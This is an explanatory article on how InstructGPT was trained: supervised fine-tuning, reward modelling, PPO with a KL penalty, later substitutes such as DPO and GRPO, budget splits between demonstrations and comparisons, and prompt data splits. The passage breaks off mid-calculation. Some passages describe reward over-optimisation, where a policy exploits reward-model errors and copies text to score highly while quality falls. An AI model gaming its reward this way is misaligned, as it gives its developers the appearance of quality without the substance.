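# The InstructGPT training recipe: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling on separate preference data, and the effect of data splits

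## The three training steps of InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI announced in January 2022. OpenAI made them by further training GPT-3, its large language model from 2020, on the work of about 40 contractors, known as labellers. The labellers wrote answers to prompts (the texts that a user sends to a model) and ranked answers that models had written. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains GPT-3 to reproduce the labellers' own answers. Reward modelling trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the labellers' rankings. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),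 and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later in 2022.

### What a base model does with an instruction

GPT-3 is a base model, which means it was trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text, most of it from the web. To generate text, the model predicts a token, adds it to the end, and predicts again. It processes an instruction like the opening of any other document, by generating a likely continuation.

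The likely continuation of a prompt is often not the answer to it. O'Connor's lecture slides *Instructions and Alignment* (2025) reproduce two such failures from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences", an early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued the sentence in English, with the dog crossing the road. These are reasonable predictions, since a web page containing one such request may well be a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 guesses at the pattern the text would follow on some random web page.

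Making a model larger does not remove the habit. Lambert gave the much later Llama 3.1 405B Base an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training of the kind described here, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

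OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the training procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The small amount of computation it used fits that explanation. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60, together under 2 per cent of the pretraining total. Prompting can unlock some of the same abilities. GPT-3 did noticeably better when the researchers put a few worked examples before the instruction, but this approach requires the user to find a prompt that works.

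### One prompt through the three steps

This section uses the moon-landing prompt again and follows it through all three steps to keep the explanation simple, but Ouyang and colleagues assembled a different dataset of prompts for each step.

In supervised fine-tuning, a labeller reads a prompt and writes a good answer to it, and the two together are called a demonstration. Training then adjusts GPT-3's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make each token of the answer more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. After thousands of demonstrations, the model's most likely continuation of a request is an answer to it.

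Imitation has limits, however. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. Training also pushes the model towards every demonstration, including the poor ones, and includes no bad answers marked as bad.

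Reward modelling supplies that information. The fine-tuned model writes between four and nine answers to the moon-landing prompt. Suppose one describes the astronauts in simple words, one is correct but too hard for a child, one explains gravity instead, and one gets the date wrong. A labeller ranks them from best to worst. Each pair of answers in the ranking gives one comparison, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and a judgement of which is better, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield thirty-six. The researchers use these comparisons to train the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. Training raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers the others, until the difference between two scores estimates the odds that a labeller would prefer one answer to the other.

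The third step needs no labeller. The fine-tuned model, now called the policy (the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions), receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy with the help of another network, the value function or critic, which predicts the score. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scores above the prediction and less probable if it scores below. It also clips each update to limit how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes for each model.

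When asked about the moon landing, the fully trained InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

The second and third steps can repeat. Labellers can rank answers from the improved policy, and the researchers can train a new reward model on those rankings and then a new policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models, with some from policies already trained with PPO.

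### The objective and the KL penalty

Ouyang and colleagues wrote the quantity that the third step maximises as follows:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

In the first bracket, *x* is a prompt and *y* is an answer that the current policy has written to it. *E* stands for an average, here over many such prompts and answers. The reward model's score is *r*, and the subscript θ stands for the reward model's parameters, which stay fixed during this step. The policy is π with the superscript RL, and training changes its parameters φ. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the policy gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*. π with the superscript SFT is a frozen copy of the supervised model from which the policy started.

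The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the policy gives an answer the same probability as the supervised model did, the ratio is one, its logarithm is zero, and there is no deduction. The deduction grows as the policy makes the answer more probable than the supervised model did. The coefficient β, which Ouyang and colleagues set at 0.02, scales the deduction. If an answer has 50 tokens and the policy has made each of them twice as probable, the logarithm of the ratio is about 35 and the deduction is about 0.69. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.69 between two answers means odds of two to one that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. The change must raise the answer's score by at least that much to offset the deduction.

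Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from settling on a single style of answer, and to keep its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are somewhat reliable. They also tested progressively weaker penalties. Labellers found that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, predicted quality kept rising while labellers' actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. This is called over-optimisation, when the reward model's score rises without a matching rise in quality as people judge it.

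The last term of the objective rewards the policy for still predicting GPT-3's original training text well. Here *x* is a passage from that text instead of a prompt, and the term has a weight γ of 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues added it because PPO had made the models worse at some standard tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuADv2 and DROP. On the 1.3B model (1.3 billion parameters), setting γ to 20 or more reversed the declines on these two sets. The researchers also tested whether a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, would be enough on the same model. They measured the penalty against the original GPT-3 and raised β to as much as 100 times its usual value, but the declines remained and the reward dropped sharply. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with the last term, which the paper labels PPO-ptx. Models trained with γ at zero are labelled "PPO".

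The frozen reference is the model the policies started from, and it comes from a different training run than the SFT model in the paper's comparisons. The reference was trained for two passes through the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in, while the SFT model in the comparisons was trained for 16 passes.

### From summaries to instructions

Most of these methods were a few years old. RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the policy with a KL penalty towards the original model. The training had no demonstration step. For continuing a text in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Summarisation went less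 well. With 60,000 comparisons, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and that the policy had learned to copy as a result.

Ziegler and colleagues also compared two ways of collecting the judgements. In the first, labellers compared only answers from the original model. In the second, they kept judging fresh answers from the policy as it changed (on-policy data), and the researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71 per cent of the time. The choice of method made no difference on the style tasks.

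Stiennon and colleagues made supervised fine-tuning the first step, which gave the sequence its present form. They trained GPT-3-style models on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, collected comparisons in large batches, and supervised the labellers much more closely. Their 1.3B model trained on feedback beat the users' summaries in 61 per cent of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size did so in 43 per cent.

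InstructGPT applied the same steps to the requests of OpenAI's customers. Its best-known result has the same form as the summarisation result, but on a larger scale. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. These comparisons support the recipe as a whole but do not isolate the effect of each step. Supervised fine-tuning alone beat GPT-3 with examples, and adding PPO improved the results further.

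### Two later substitutes: DPO and GRPO

Researchers have since learned much about the recipe by replacing some of its parts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, each measured against the SFT model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues note in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) that β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the SFT model acts as an implicit reward.

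Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the reward and the reinforcement learning but drops PPO's critic. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) version, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer counts as good or bad relative to a baseline computed from the whole group's rewards.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work favours methods without a critic, such as GRPO, over PPO. Lambert now divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

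### Four meanings of "held out"

Writers on these methods call data "held out" in at least four senses, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one sense for evidence about another.

A stage split is the assignment of prompts to training stages, which determines whether a stage uses prompts that no earlier stage has used. Ouyang and colleagues made a different dataset for each of their three steps, while Huang and colleagues, who reproduced the summarisation work, ran PPO on the same prompts they had used for supervised fine-tuning. Two questions about the stage split are whether a reward model learns better from prompts the SFT model has never seen, and whether PPO can reuse prompts from earlier stages.

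Within a single stage, researchers also keep some data out of training to measure progress. This evaluation split usually divides the data into training, validation and test parts. Researchers use the validation part to make choices such as when to stop training or which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to pass on, so it cannot also serve as an untouched final test. Two stages can share all their prompts and still each have a valid evaluation split.

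Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so the customer prompts in the validation and test sets came from people whose prompts were not in the training set. They also hired a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data. Any claim that InstructGPT serves people other than those who shaped it depends on these divisions. Similar tasks also need to be held out together. O'Connor's slides mention a collection of instruction data with 25 separate datasets on whether one sentence follows from another. Withholding one of them while training on the other 24 is a poor test of how a model handles a new task, so researchers withhold the whole cluster.

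A reward model is held out if the policy never trained against it. Detecting over-optimisation requires either human evaluation or a second reward model trained on different comparisons, which helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Testing on new prompts with the first reward model is not enough, because a policy that has learned to exploit an error in that model can exploit the same error on new prompts and still score highly.

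## How much to spend on demonstrations and how much on comparisons

InstructGPT's labellers wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, and a team with a fixed labelling budget has to decide how much of each to pay for. Ouyang and colleagues describe one way of dividing the work and report no trials of others. The evidence on this decision comes from later experiments, which mostly use DPO or GRPO instead of a learned reward model and PPO.

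### Experiments with up to 20,000 examples

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, report more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They started from base models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained each one for a single task: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions or solving grade-school maths problems. The total budget ranged from 100 to 20,000 labelled examples. The SFT share, the fraction of the budget spent on demonstrations, was 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent. The rest went to comparisons, which the researchers used for DPO after supervised fine-tuning. With a budget of 10,000 and an SFT share of 25 per cent, a model trained on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 comparisons. Demonstrations and comparisons counted equally towards the budget, as if they cost the same.

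Supervised fine-tuning alone gave the best results with fewer than about 1,000 examples, but mixes with more comparisons did better above that number. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), another method that trains directly on preference data.

On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a 25 per cent SFT share did as well as 20,000 with a 75 per cent share. The larger set had 15,000 demonstrations to the smaller set's 1,250, and 5,000 comparisons to its 3,750, so almost all of the extra examples were demonstrations. In maths, the extra demonstrations may have added little partly because they repeated problems. They came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems with about 7,500 training problems, so 15,000 demonstrations would have to include multiple solutions to the same problem. Comparisons also had limited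 value in maths, where the best mix was only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning alone.

### The cold-start problem

Even if fewer demonstrations are better, having none can limit how much a model gains from comparisons. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, the smaller models barely improved on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, given enough comparisons, but made only modest progress in maths. The researchers call this the cold-start problem.

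A few demonstrations recovered most of the lost performance. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a fixed budget of 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. Even these small shares greatly improved maths results, while instruction following improved more gradually. They report that using under 10 per cent of the budget for demonstrations improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20 per cent.

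They also read 50 of each model's maths answers to find out what went wrong. The prompt asked for numbered steps, followed by the final number on its own line, but the base model often wrote just a number or a short phrase. The model trained on 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations wrote more steps but still did not follow the format, and its answers averaged 568 characters, against 457 in the training data. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons followed the format, and its answers averaged 446 characters.

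In one problem, two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200. The model trained only on comparisons repeated a line ending in "38 + 0" and never reached an answer. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out its steps correctly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. Only the model trained on both kinds of data answered $104.

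The loss functions help explain the failure. For a demonstration *y* of how to answer prompt *x*, the supervised loss is −log π(*y*|*x*), which falls only if the model becomes more likely to write that answer. For a preferred answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, the DPO loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}$$

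Here π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the starting model, β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever Δ rises. If training halves the probability of the rejected answer and leaves that of the preferred answer unchanged, Δ rises by log 2, but the model is no more likely to write the preferred answer. This is a serious weakness when the base model almost never writes in the desired style.

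Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the problem to the starting model. Step-by-step solutions are far from what the base model usually writes, and DPO tends to penalise large departures from it. When they lowered β to weaken this penalty, maths scores rose slightly, which fits their explanation. Supervised fine-tuning solves the problem more directly by giving DPO a starting model that already writes in the right style.

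Reinforcement learning can also stall without demonstrations, in this case because rewards are too rare to learn from. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, study a simplified learner that makes *T* yes-or-no decisions in a row and receives a reward only if all of them are right. If each decision is right with probability *P*, the chance of a reward is *P*<sup>*T*</sup>. With 12 decisions and random guessing, the learner earns a reward about once in 4,096 attempts and learns nothing from the others. If supervised training first raises *P* to 0.8, it earns a reward about once in 15 attempts. Patel and colleagues saw a similar stall in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on GSM8K. Its reward stayed near zero at first without supervised fine-tuning and rose faster with it.

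The same thing can happen with an unusual answer format. *BAGEN* (2026) studied whether AI agents can estimate the resources a task will use. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone did not reliably learn to give their estimates as intervals, and they ended up calling every task impossible. However, Raghavendra and colleagues note that DeepSeek improved a base model's reasoning through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. In Patel and colleagues' terms, this can work if the base model already succeeds often enough to earn some rewards.

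In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about DNA and RNA, dividing a fixed total of eight passes through the training data between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. One to three supervised passes generally gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem. On DNA, the best mixes reached about 0.78, while purely supervised models reached 0.68 to 0.71. The experiment divided training passes, not a labelling budget, so it supports a brief supervised stage but doesn't show how many demonstrations to buy.

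### How exact the share has to be

Finding the best share matters only if other shares are noticeably worse. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, therefore measured what they call the near-optimal region, the set of SFT shares whose results come within a chosen tolerance of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, r \in [0,1] : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\}$$

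In this formula, *r* is the SFT share, *P*(*r*) is the trained model's score with that share, and ε is the tolerance. If the best share gives 80 per cent accuracy and the tolerance is 10 per cent, the region contains every share that gives at least 72 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested the same four tasks and the same five shares, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. At a 10 per cent tolerance, the region covered 55 to 75 per cent of all possible shares for most tasks. These widths are averages over budgets of 5,000 examples or more, because results at smaller budgets were noisy. A finer check with nine shares on two of the tasks gave similar results.

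The range of near-optimal shares is wide partly because training changed some scores very little. Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before any training and about 2.3 after it, so almost any share was near-optimal. The 10 per cent tolerance is also generous, since many teams would not accept 72 per cent accuracy if they could have had 80.

Shares that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one in the same family, though the range of near-optimal shares carried over more reliably than the single best share. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the smallest model in the family with each of the five shares, finding the range of shares that perform within 5 or 10 per cent of the best, and using the midpoint of that range for the large model. On runs with models from 1B to 8B, this choice met the 5 per cent tolerance in 94.3 per cent of cases and the 10 per cent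 tolerance in 97.1 per cent. They also compared guidance from a small model with simply choosing a 50 per cent share, and the table shows how often each approach landed in the larger model's near-optimal range.

| Model family and task | Tolerance | Guided by small model | Fixed 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Llama, instruction following | 5% | 95% | 40% |
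| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama, helpfulness | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama, instruction following | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The small-model runs need little computing, about $2 for five runs of 10,000 examples on a 1B model, but they need a lot of labels. Testing both extremes at the full budget, all demonstrations and all comparisons, takes a full budget of each. A team that pays people for labels would have to buy twice as many as it planned to find out how to divide them. Wang and colleagues used public datasets and did not count the cost of the search. Their procedure makes most sense for a team that already has similar data or can generate a cheap substitute.

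The region generally widened as models grew, but Wang and colleagues caution that this depends on how they define tolerance. A tolerance of 10 per cent is 4 points for a score of 40 and 8 points for a score of 80, so a better model automatically gets more room. They repeated the analysis with a fixed margin in points, based on the smallest model's best score. The widening mostly persisted for Qwen. For Llama, the region widened and then narrowed on instruction following, and shrank to a single share at 8B on maths. The original result therefore does not establish that larger models are less sensitive to the division.

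### Whether the two studies conflict

Raghavendra and colleagues found that a good division can perform as well as a worse one with four times as much data, while Wang and colleagues found that many divisions perform about equally well. Both can be true because additional data brings diminishing returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one division scores 70 with 5,000 examples and 73 with 20,000, while another needs 20,000 examples to score 70. The better division reaches 70 with a quarter of the labels, but at 20,000 examples the worse one still gets 96 per cent of the best score, which is within a 5 per cent tolerance. The choice of division therefore matters much more to a team that wants to save labels than to one that has already bought them.

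The studies also agree that some demonstrations are necessary. Wang and colleagues left the option of using no demonstrations out of their analysis of unequal prices because it consistently did worse than the others. They accept that supervised fine-tuning alone is best at around 1,000 examples, but they cite Raghavendra and colleagues for this, and their own results at small budgets are noisy, so the evidence for that threshold comes mainly from one study.

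Even where the studies agree, they are not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues reused most of Raghavendra and colleagues' datasets and processing, including the synthetic maths data. They changed some of the scoring, however. Raghavendra and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge summaries against reference summaries, while Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference. Word overlap can miss improvements that a judge would notice, which may have made the shares look more alike. Wang and colleagues also used learning rates one-fifth as high and usually made one pass through the data instead of two, which could have had the same effect.

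### What the labels cost

The main experiments in both studies treat demonstrations and comparisons as equally expensive. For human labels, Raghavendra and colleagues cite prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, but these prices are not a good guide to the cost of InstructGPT's data. The demonstration prices come from *Dynabench* (2021) and cover creating and checking one example in SNLI (about $0.50), MultiNLI (about $0.64) or ANLI (about $1.00), which are datasets for classifying whether one sentence follows from another. A full answer to an open-ended request probably costs more. The comparison price is an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) for 304 words of text at Google Cloud's list price of about $0.11 per 50 words. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

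Suppose a team has $20,000, pays $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, and wants a quarter of its examples to be demonstrations. One demonstration and three comparisons cost $3.01 together, so the budget covers roughly 6,600 demonstrations and 19,900 comparisons. The team would spend about a third of its budget on demonstrations, even though they are only a quarter of the examples.

Now suppose that a demonstration costs $10 and a comparison $1. With three comparisons for every demonstration, the same budget covers only about 1,500 demonstrations and 4,600 comparisons, and demonstrations take 77 per cent of the money. If the team instead spent a quarter of its money on demonstrations, it would get 500 demonstrations and 15,000 comparisons, so demonstrations would make up about 3 per cent of the examples. A recommended share of 25 per cent is therefore ambiguous unless it is specified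 as a share of examples or of money.

Raghavendra and colleagues simulated demonstration-to-comparison price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. At most of these ratios, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons. Wang and colleagues split the budget by money instead of by number of examples, and found that the range of near-optimal splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. One reason may be that at a ratio of 10:1, spending 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the money on demonstrations makes them only about 3, 9 or 23 per cent of the examples. These shares are all small, so it is less surprising that they perform similarly.

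Wang and colleagues also tried a budget of computing time, in which a DPO example takes about twice as much as a supervised one. With the ratio reversed, there was much less freedom in how to split the budget. For the 1B Llama model on maths, only one split was near-optimal, even at a 10 per cent tolerance. At 8B, near-optimal splits covered a quarter of the range.

Cost is much less of a constraint when the labels come from an AI model. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison for maths data from GPT-4o. At those prices, 5,000 demonstrations and 15,000 comparisons would cost $28.

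### InstructGPT's division and the limits of the evidence

InstructGPT's training data contained 12,725 demonstrations and 33,207 prompts with ranked answers, so the SFT share was about 28 per cent by prompt. This is close to the 25 per cent share that did well in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, but their comparisons had only two answers each, while each of OpenAI's rankings had four to nine answers and so counts as 6 to 36 comparisons. That would make between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total, and an SFT share of 1 to 6 per cent when counted by comparison.

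Neither way of counting is fully satisfactory. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking are highly correlated, so the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine answers carry less information than 36 from different prompts. Comparisons from one ranking can also be cheaper. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3 for a pair of answers judged by three people and about ¥150 for a prompt with nine answers. Buying 36 separate pairs would cost about ¥227. It is not possible to calculate how OpenAI divided InstructGPT's labelling money without knowing what it paid for each kind of work.

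The training method also differs. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, while OpenAI used them to train a reward model. Using a reward model could make each comparison more valuable, because the model goes on to score many new answers, or less valuable, because the policy can exploit the model's errors. Wang and colleagues did not test PPO. Their GRPO experiments do not answer the question either, since they generally used the tasks' own evaluation measures as rewards and did not train a reward model on comparisons from the budget.

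Both studies also trained their models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices called adapters. Both used adapters of rank 32. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, an adapter of that rank has about 1.6 per cent as many parameters. Wang and colleagues defend LoRA as a reasonable approximation to full fine-tuning, and it made so many runs feasible. But Fesser and colleagues found that the two stages need different adapter sizes. On their RNA task, supervised fine-tuning clearly benefited when the rank rose from 16 to 64 or 256, while reinforcement learning gained little above 16. If the same is true of the tasks in the two studies, rank 32 may have limited supervised fine-tuning more than preference training and made demonstrations look less valuable than they would be with full fine-tuning.

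## Dividing the prompts among the stages and holding some out

Once a team knows roughly how many demonstrations and comparisons it can collect, it must decide which prompts to use for each. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided the prompts among supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, and held out some of each stage's prompts for evaluation.

| Stage | Author of the prompts | Training | Validation |
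|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Labellers | 11,295 | 1,550 |
| SFT | Customers | 1,430 | 103 |
| **SFT** | **Total** | **12,725** | **1,653** |
| Reward model | Labellers | 6,623 | 3,488 |
| Reward model | Customers | 26,584 | 14,399 |
| **Reward model** | **Total** | **33,207** | **17,887** |
| **PPO** | **Customers only** | **31,144** | **16,185** |

A separate test set, for comparing the finished models, had another 3,196 customer prompts. The validation sets for reward modelling and PPO are unusually large, with about a third of each stage's prompts, compared with only 11 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

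### Why the stages have different kinds of prompts

The table shows that customers wrote 11 per cent of the training prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 80 per cent of those for reward modelling and all of those for PPO, so OpenAI cannot have shuffled one pool of prompts and divided it among the three stages.

This is partly because people rarely sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so at first OpenAI had few to train on and asked its labellers to write some. The labellers made up tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material and released it as a beta in early 2021. It then collected the prompts that customers typed into the Playground, its web page for trying out models. It left out prompts from customers' finished products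 because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground, where a notice told users that OpenAI might train on their prompts.

The prompts also get shorter from stage to stage. The mean length of a training prompt is 408 tokens for supervised fine-tuning, 199 for reward modelling and 166 for PPO. Most of the difference comes from who wrote the prompts. In the SFT data, labellers' prompts average 437 tokens and customers' prompts 153, slightly less than the PPO average. Many of the labellers' prompts are long because they contain worked examples, such as several tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative" followed by one for the model to classify. The right answer to such a prompt may be a single word, and the median demonstration is 18 tokens long for a labeller's prompt, against 39 for a customer's. Much of the SFT data therefore trained the model on answers shorter than customers usually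 needed.

The prompts also differ in content between stages. Labellers marked 0.9 per cent of the SFT training prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9 per cent of the reward-modelling training prompts. They marked 27 per cent of the SFT prompts as closed-domain, meaning that the answer should use only information in the prompt, compared with 19 per cent for reward modelling and 12 per cent in the test set. These percentages are approximate because the labellers did not annotate every prompt for every property.

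InstructGPT cannot show whether a reward model learns better from prompts the SFT model has never seen, because its reward-modelling prompts differed from the SFT prompts in author, length and subject. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

### The rules for customers' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues applied four rules to the prompts from customers:

- **Deduplication.** They looked for prompts that shared a long opening and removed the near-duplicates.
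- **A cap.** They kept at most 200 prompts from any one user, so no user could supply more than 0.8 per cent of the customers' prompts for training the reward model.
- **Splitting by user.** They put all of a user's prompts on the same side of the split.
- **Removal of personal data.** They filtered the training prompts for personal information to keep the models from learning private details about customers.

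"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes the last rule as applying only to training prompts, so the validation sets may contain more of certain requests, such as rewriting a CV, than the training sets do.

The paper applies both the cap and the split by user ID in the main text but by organisation in the appendix, which gives the cap as "roughly" 200. The shorter main text in the NeurIPS version mentions splitting by user but gives no cap. The two versions also describe deduplication differently, one as a search for prompts that share an opening and the other as a search for prompts that another prompt contains in full.

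Whether prompts are split by user or by organisation could matter a great deal. Suppose five colleagues at a travel company use the same template to write hotel descriptions. Splitting by user could put three of them in the training data and two in the validation data, so the model would be tested on a template it had already been trained on. The cap would also allow the company 1,000 prompts, compared with about 200 if the unit were the organisation. Splitting by organisation would keep the five together, which better fits the aim given in the appendix of having different uses in the validation and training data. We can't tell from the paper which unit OpenAI used, but organisation is the safer choice for a team that has the information.

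### How many customers each set represents

Ouyang and colleagues report the average number of prompts per customer in each set. Dividing the number of customer prompts in a set by this average gives the approximate number of customers in that set.

| Set | Customers' prompts | Prompts per customer | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, training | 1,430 | 1.65 | 867 |
| SFT, validation | 103 | 1.87 | 55 |
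| Reward model, training | 26,584 | 5.35 | 4,969 |
| Reward model, validation | 14,399 | 27.96 | 515 |
| PPO, training | 31,144 | 6.01 | 5,182 |
| PPO, validation | 16,185 | 31.55 | 513 |
| Test | 3,196 | 1.81 | 1,766 |

This calculation assumes that the averages leave out the labellers' prompts. The reward model's validation set supports this. Dividing its 14,399 customer prompts by 515 customers gives the set's average of 27.96 prompts per customer, but no whole number of customers gives that average for all 17,887 prompts, which include the labellers'.

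In both reward modelling and PPO, validation customers wrote about five times as many prompts each as training customers. Choosing customers at random would almost never produce such a gap. In reward modelling, customers averaged 7.5 prompts overall, while the 515 validation customers averaged 28. Even if prompts were spread as unevenly as a cap of 200 per customer allows, a random group of that size would usually average within about three prompts of 7.5. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have filtered the training prompts more heavily or applied the cap only to them.

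The number of customers matters because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. If a model handles one of them well, it will probably handle the next one well too, so the second prompt adds less information than a prompt from someone new. A common approximation for the number of independent prompts that a set is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number per customer, and ρ measures how similar the results are for prompts from the same customer. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than results for prompts from different people. If ρ is 1, they are identical, and the set is worth only as many prompts as it has customers.

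Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of prompts satisfactorily. If ρ is 0, the 95 per cent margin of error is 0.7 percentage points on the customers' prompts in the reward model's validation set and 1.6 points on the test set. If ρ is 0.3, the margins are 2.3 and 1.8 points, so the test set is more precise despite having less than a quarter as many prompts. The two are equally precise when ρ is about 0.15. Ouyang and colleagues do not report ρ, and the formula understates the margin of error when a few customers wrote most of the prompts. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of the noise but does not make the 515 customers more representative of other people.

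The SFT validation set is much weaker evidence about customers. It has only 103 customer prompts, from 55 customers, so the margin of error for the same model is at least 9 points. Labellers wrote the other 94 per cent of the set, so its overall score mainly reflects how well a model answers labellers' prompts.

### How near-duplicates leak into validation

An example shows why the prompts should be split by customer. Suppose a bookshop has sent ten prompts, each with a description of a different novel followed by the instruction "Write a two-line blurb for this book," and 90 other customers have sent one prompt each. Removing prompts that share an opening would leave all ten of the bookshop's prompts in place, because each one starts with a different description.

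Suppose the team picks 20 of the 100 prompts at random for validation. On average, two of the bookshop's prompts will be in the validation set and eight in training, and there is about a 90 per cent chance that the bookshop will have prompts in both. Say the model succeeds on half of the prompts from customers it has not trained on, but on all of the bookshop's prompts once it has practised the template. With two bookshop prompts in the validation set, its expected score is

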